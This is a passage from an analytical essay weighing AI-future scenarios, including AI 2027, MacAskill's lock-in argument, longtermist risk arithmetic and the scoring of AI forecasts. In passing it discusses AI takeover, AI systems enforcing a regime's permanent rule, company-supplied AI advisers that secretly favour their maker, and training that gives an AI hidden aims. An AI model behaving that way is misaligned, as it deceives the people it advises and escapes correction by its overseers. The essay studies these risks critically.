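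Webb describes a slow loss of choice, which makes it urgent to address the default settings in today's products. In her account, no single event would force a government to act. An official guided by it would look closely at phones, data records and household devices, and could miss an unreleased model that only a company's own staff can use.

Critics of market power think the urgent tasks are to protect competition, wages and tax revenue. Most of their remedies work inside one country, even though the jobs lost may be in another. Call centres and similar services, for example, employ well over a million people in the Philippines. If American chatbots took over that work, the US Treasury could tax the profits far more easily than the Philippine government could. A plan to share the gains among American voters would do nothing for the Filipinos who had lost their jobs.

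Even without a coup, an elected government can use AI against people who cannot vote in its elections. People who worry about a coup may overlook this danger because they focus on who commands AI weapons and who can secretly use a company's best model. One of Anthropic's two limits in its dispute with the Pentagon protected Americans from mass surveillance but did not cover anyone else.

Extinction would affect everyone, but in *AI 2027* a committee in Washington and a small circle in Beijing make the decisions. That leaves out places with real influence, such as Taiwan, home to the chipmaker TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A focus on extinction can also make present harms look minor. The best-known scenarios hardly mention the low-paid workers who help train AI. In 2023, Time magazine reported that a contractor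 for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material.

The harms also differ in how easily people could undo them. A regulator can change a default setting within months, and a legislature can rewrite a tax law within a few years. But a government that no longer needed soldiers or workers might be impossible to remove.

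### How an institution could outlast its founders

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve an institution's aims for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions change partly because their members die and each generation understands the founders differently. An AI system consists of data, which a computer can copy exactly.

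The founders would write down their aims in as much detail as they liked and train an AI to understand and pursue them. They would give that AI the power to enforce the aims, for example by putting it in charge of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the AI systems in use learned and changed, the institution would restart an original copy and ask it whether the systems' decisions still matched the founders' aims. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes this procedure and compares it to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

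Copying protects data surprisingly well. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in any year, damage to one copy does not affect the others, and once a year the institution restores any copy that differs from the majority. With three copies, most of them would be damaged in the same year about once in 330,000 years. With nine, that would happen about once in eight trillion years.

MacAskill considers a wider class of events than lock-in. He calls an effect persistently path-dependent if history could easily have gone another way, if the effect lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably makes the future better or worse. The rulers in such a future might be free to change their society but never want to. He imagines a Stalin who trained AI copies of himself and put one in every senior post. Later rulers might not need surveillance if they could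 design the beings they ruled to be loyal.

MacAskill argues that history could settle into a lasting state despite the constant upheaval of past centuries, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles. He thinks rulers could reach that state in stages, using 10 secure years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

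If the rulers have a 90 percent chance of getting through each stage, they have about a 17 percent chance of completing the 17 stages that add up to a million years. If their risk of failure instead starts at 10 percent and halves at every stage, they have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. Permanence therefore depends on that risk falling steadily. Advanced AI might allow that, but no past regime has kept its risk falling for long.

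### Rivals, quarrels, errors and drifting aims

The argument holds only if developers learn how to give an AI lasting aims, somebody gives such an AI real power, no outsider is strong enough to overthrow it, and the people in control don't change course.

Rivals are the most obvious obstacle to permanent control, since company leaders who had seized the American government would still face China and everyone else. MacAskill expects that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI, would probably put one country or alliance far ahead of the rest. Otherwise, he thinks a balance of power could still become permanent if defence became much easier than attack or if countries signed treaties for AI to enforce. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill replies that there will eventually be nothing left to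 invent, but nobody knows whether that is true or how long it would take.

Founders can also quarrel. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* leaves control with a committee, some of whose members dream of ruling alone. An AI enforcer would keep working after its founders fell out, but they would first have to agree on its instructions. Each founder has a reason to insist that the instructions can be amended later, which would also let somebody undo the lock-in.

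If the founders write bad instructions, exact copying preserves the mistake, so the institution can last even though it doesn't do what they wanted. Everyone else still has to live with the result. Mistakes are a greater threat to permanence if the institution faces an emergency that its designers never imagined. A flaw in the original would be in all nine copies, so the institution would have no sound copy to restore.

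Drift in the institution's aims is harder to judge. An AI must learn in order to govern a changing world, but as it learns it may come to understand its aims differently. Restarting the original AI could help, but it would know nothing about the intervening centuries, so whoever briefed it would influence its ruling. Similarly, a revived James Madison, asked whether the police may search phone records, would depend heavily on the person who explained phones to him.

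Even if these objections are right, AI could remove two common reasons that dictatorships end or soften: the death of the ruler and the disloyalty of the people who carry out orders. A regime with obedient AI and no strong rival could therefore last much longer than any in history. The claim about millions of years is far harder to support. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime's annual risk of collapse would have to stay below about 0.7 in a million, and no one could verify such a figure in advance. But a tyranny of 200 years would be bad enough to justify most of the safeguards Forethought proposes against coups.

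### Why distant generations change the calculation

Longtermists give great weight to how present choices affect the distant future, because they believe that a person born in 10,000 years counts as much as one alive today and that far more people could live in the future than live now. Suppose one danger is certain to harm everyone for 30 years, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing the same harm for a million years. If the population stays the same size, the second danger causes an average of 1,000 years of harm, more than 30 times as much as the first. Anyone who accepts this calculation will worry more about a small chance of permanent tyranny than about a generation of unfair loan decisions.

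Many longtermists have concentrated on extinction because it is the clearest case of a permanent loss. MacAskill thinks this is too narrow. He thinks that if humans died out, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle this part of space. On those figures, the chance that human extinction would leave this part of space empty is at most about a quarter. An AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation too, so anyone who calls that outcome a lasting loss has to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one.

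MacAskill argues that people who can make that judgement can also compare a future shaped by one ruler or country with a future shaped by another. On this view, a coup, like extinction, is a danger to the distant future. He estimates that events this century, mostly ones other than extinction or an AI takeover, will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, a reader's essay, calls his arguments "surprisingly robust" but acknowledges that many of the measures he favours may have no effect.

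David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a long future is unlikely if the risk stays high. If civilisation has a 20 percent chance of destruction every century, it will survive only about four more centuries on average, so making one century safe gains much less than longtermists suppose. Their argument requires the risk to be high now and very low later. MacAskill gives reasons to expect that, since he thinks advanced technology would make society more stable, but those reasons depend on the same uncertain premises as the case for lock-in.

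Others think that people have duties to those who will exist but no duty to bring more people into existence. This view weakens the case for preventing extinction more than the case for preventing permanent tyranny, because people born under the tyranny would suffer from it. Still others don't accept that a tiny probability can outweigh a certain harm just because it is multiplied by a huge number. These disagreements affect policy less when the chance of disaster is large. For example, if an AI takeover had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone now alive, that would be reason enough to prevent it, even without counting future generations.

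### Scenario planning and forecasting

Planners have long used scenarios to test their plans, without treating them as predictions. In the early 1970s, a team led by Pierre Wack at the oil company Shell wrote several stories about the oil market, including one in which exporting countries forced up the price. Managers could check how well their plans would work in each. When the price rose sharply in 1973, they had already thought about what to do.

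A scenario planner writes stories that differ in whatever matters most to a decision, and need not say which is most likely. A forecaster gives a date or a probability that others can check. Webb is a planner in this sense. Kokotajlo and his co-authors want to do both. They call *AI 2027* one of many possible futures but also write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." One of them, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out the details produces specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

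The cost of detail is easy to underestimate. The story of Apex AI needs at least six things to happen. One company automates AI research months before its rivals, the government creates a secret council, and the company gets seats on it. The company also supplies the council's AI advisers, those advisers favour the company, and nobody capable of exposing them does so. Suppose that each step has a 70 percent chance once the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. Longer stories do worse:

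| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Detail nevertheless makes a story more convincing, because each step seems to explain the next. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1982 on 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it happens only if the first does too, but the typical estimate for it was more than three times as high.

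Critics can misuse the same arithmetic. Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that there was "some very small probability" of events going exactly as *AI 2027* describes. That is true of any detailed story, even an unremarkable one about next year. The danger may be much more likely than any one account of it. If there were ten mutually exclusive routes to rule by a few people, each with a 2 percent chance, the total risk would be 20 percent.

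A scenario can be useful even if its probability is unknown, because it can show which step matters most. The Apex story, for example, leads readers to ask whether a real government would have a second, independent forecast.

### How *AI 2027* has scored

Kokotajlo's earlier 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had some success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right. The exceptions include American chip restrictions, which he predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022, and a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he is not a neutral judge.

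The AI Futures Project graded its newer scenario in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The team estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, events that the scenario places a year after its starting point would take about 18 months. The table includes one prediction that the team graded later, in August.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
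|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | 0 to 2 months among the top American companies |
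| China merges its AI research by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

The overall grade depends on how the team combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the team averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. If every prediction had counted equally, the mean would have been 75 percent and the median 84 percent. One result also depends on which version of the team's forecast is used. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was slightly ahead of the central path in the team's model, but at only 66 percent of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

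In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of that increase may reflect a different test, because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Their biggest error was about how much public attention AI would get, and they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it. They may have, but forecasters who question a measure only after it lowers their score will tend to grade themselves generously. Lifland and colleagues also said their new forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so if companies or governments slow it down, a missed date will no longer show that the forecast was wrong.

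During 2025 the team moved its predicted dates for the main events later, and that November Marcus declared the scenario "officially" postponed. But a year later, Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A METR report of 5 November had concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

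Other observers disagree about how much to change their minds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the forecasts are far too fast. He cites data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. In that data, the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than tests suggest. OpenAI's figure for task length also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had predicted. Naam's evidence deserves considerable weight because it concerns actual work, though he acknowledges having little comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied.

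The grades so far mostly cover the less disturbing parts of the scenario. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that anyone can check benchmark scores and revenue, but that claims about whether a model is aligned can't yet be measured. A forecaster could be right about revenue for two years and still be wrong about whether training gives an AI hidden aims.

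### Whether the scenarios advertise the firms

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, object to the whole genre in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who promise wonders from AI and people who predict doom share an almost religious faith in the technology. According to Scroll.in's summary, they fear that this faith dominates the debate and lets technology companies keep control of AI's development. In a passage quoted by the design magazine Eye, they also say that people who worry about humanity's future should be working to cut carbon emissions. Marcus calls material like *AI 2027* practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, since investors pay more for a company that they believe is close to building superintelligence.

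A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, just as drug companies profit from fear of real diseases. The charge also fits some of the authors poorly. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million in shares. Larsen helped write the July proposal for a verified slowdown. Fear has brought the firms lawsuits as well as investors.

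Bender and Hanna are more persuasive about the effects of these stories than about their purpose. They conclude that hype doesn't have to be true to do harm, according to netwars' 2025 review of their book, *The AI Con*. A legislator who believes that superintelligence is a year away may agree to leave it to a few trusted companies, or may help them hurry in order to beat China. Either decision would suit the companies, whatever the storyteller wanted. The suspicion that a story serves the companies is most useful when applied to the remedy it proposes. Webb's book is more open to that suspicion than *AI 2027*, because its remedy is to strengthen the firms.
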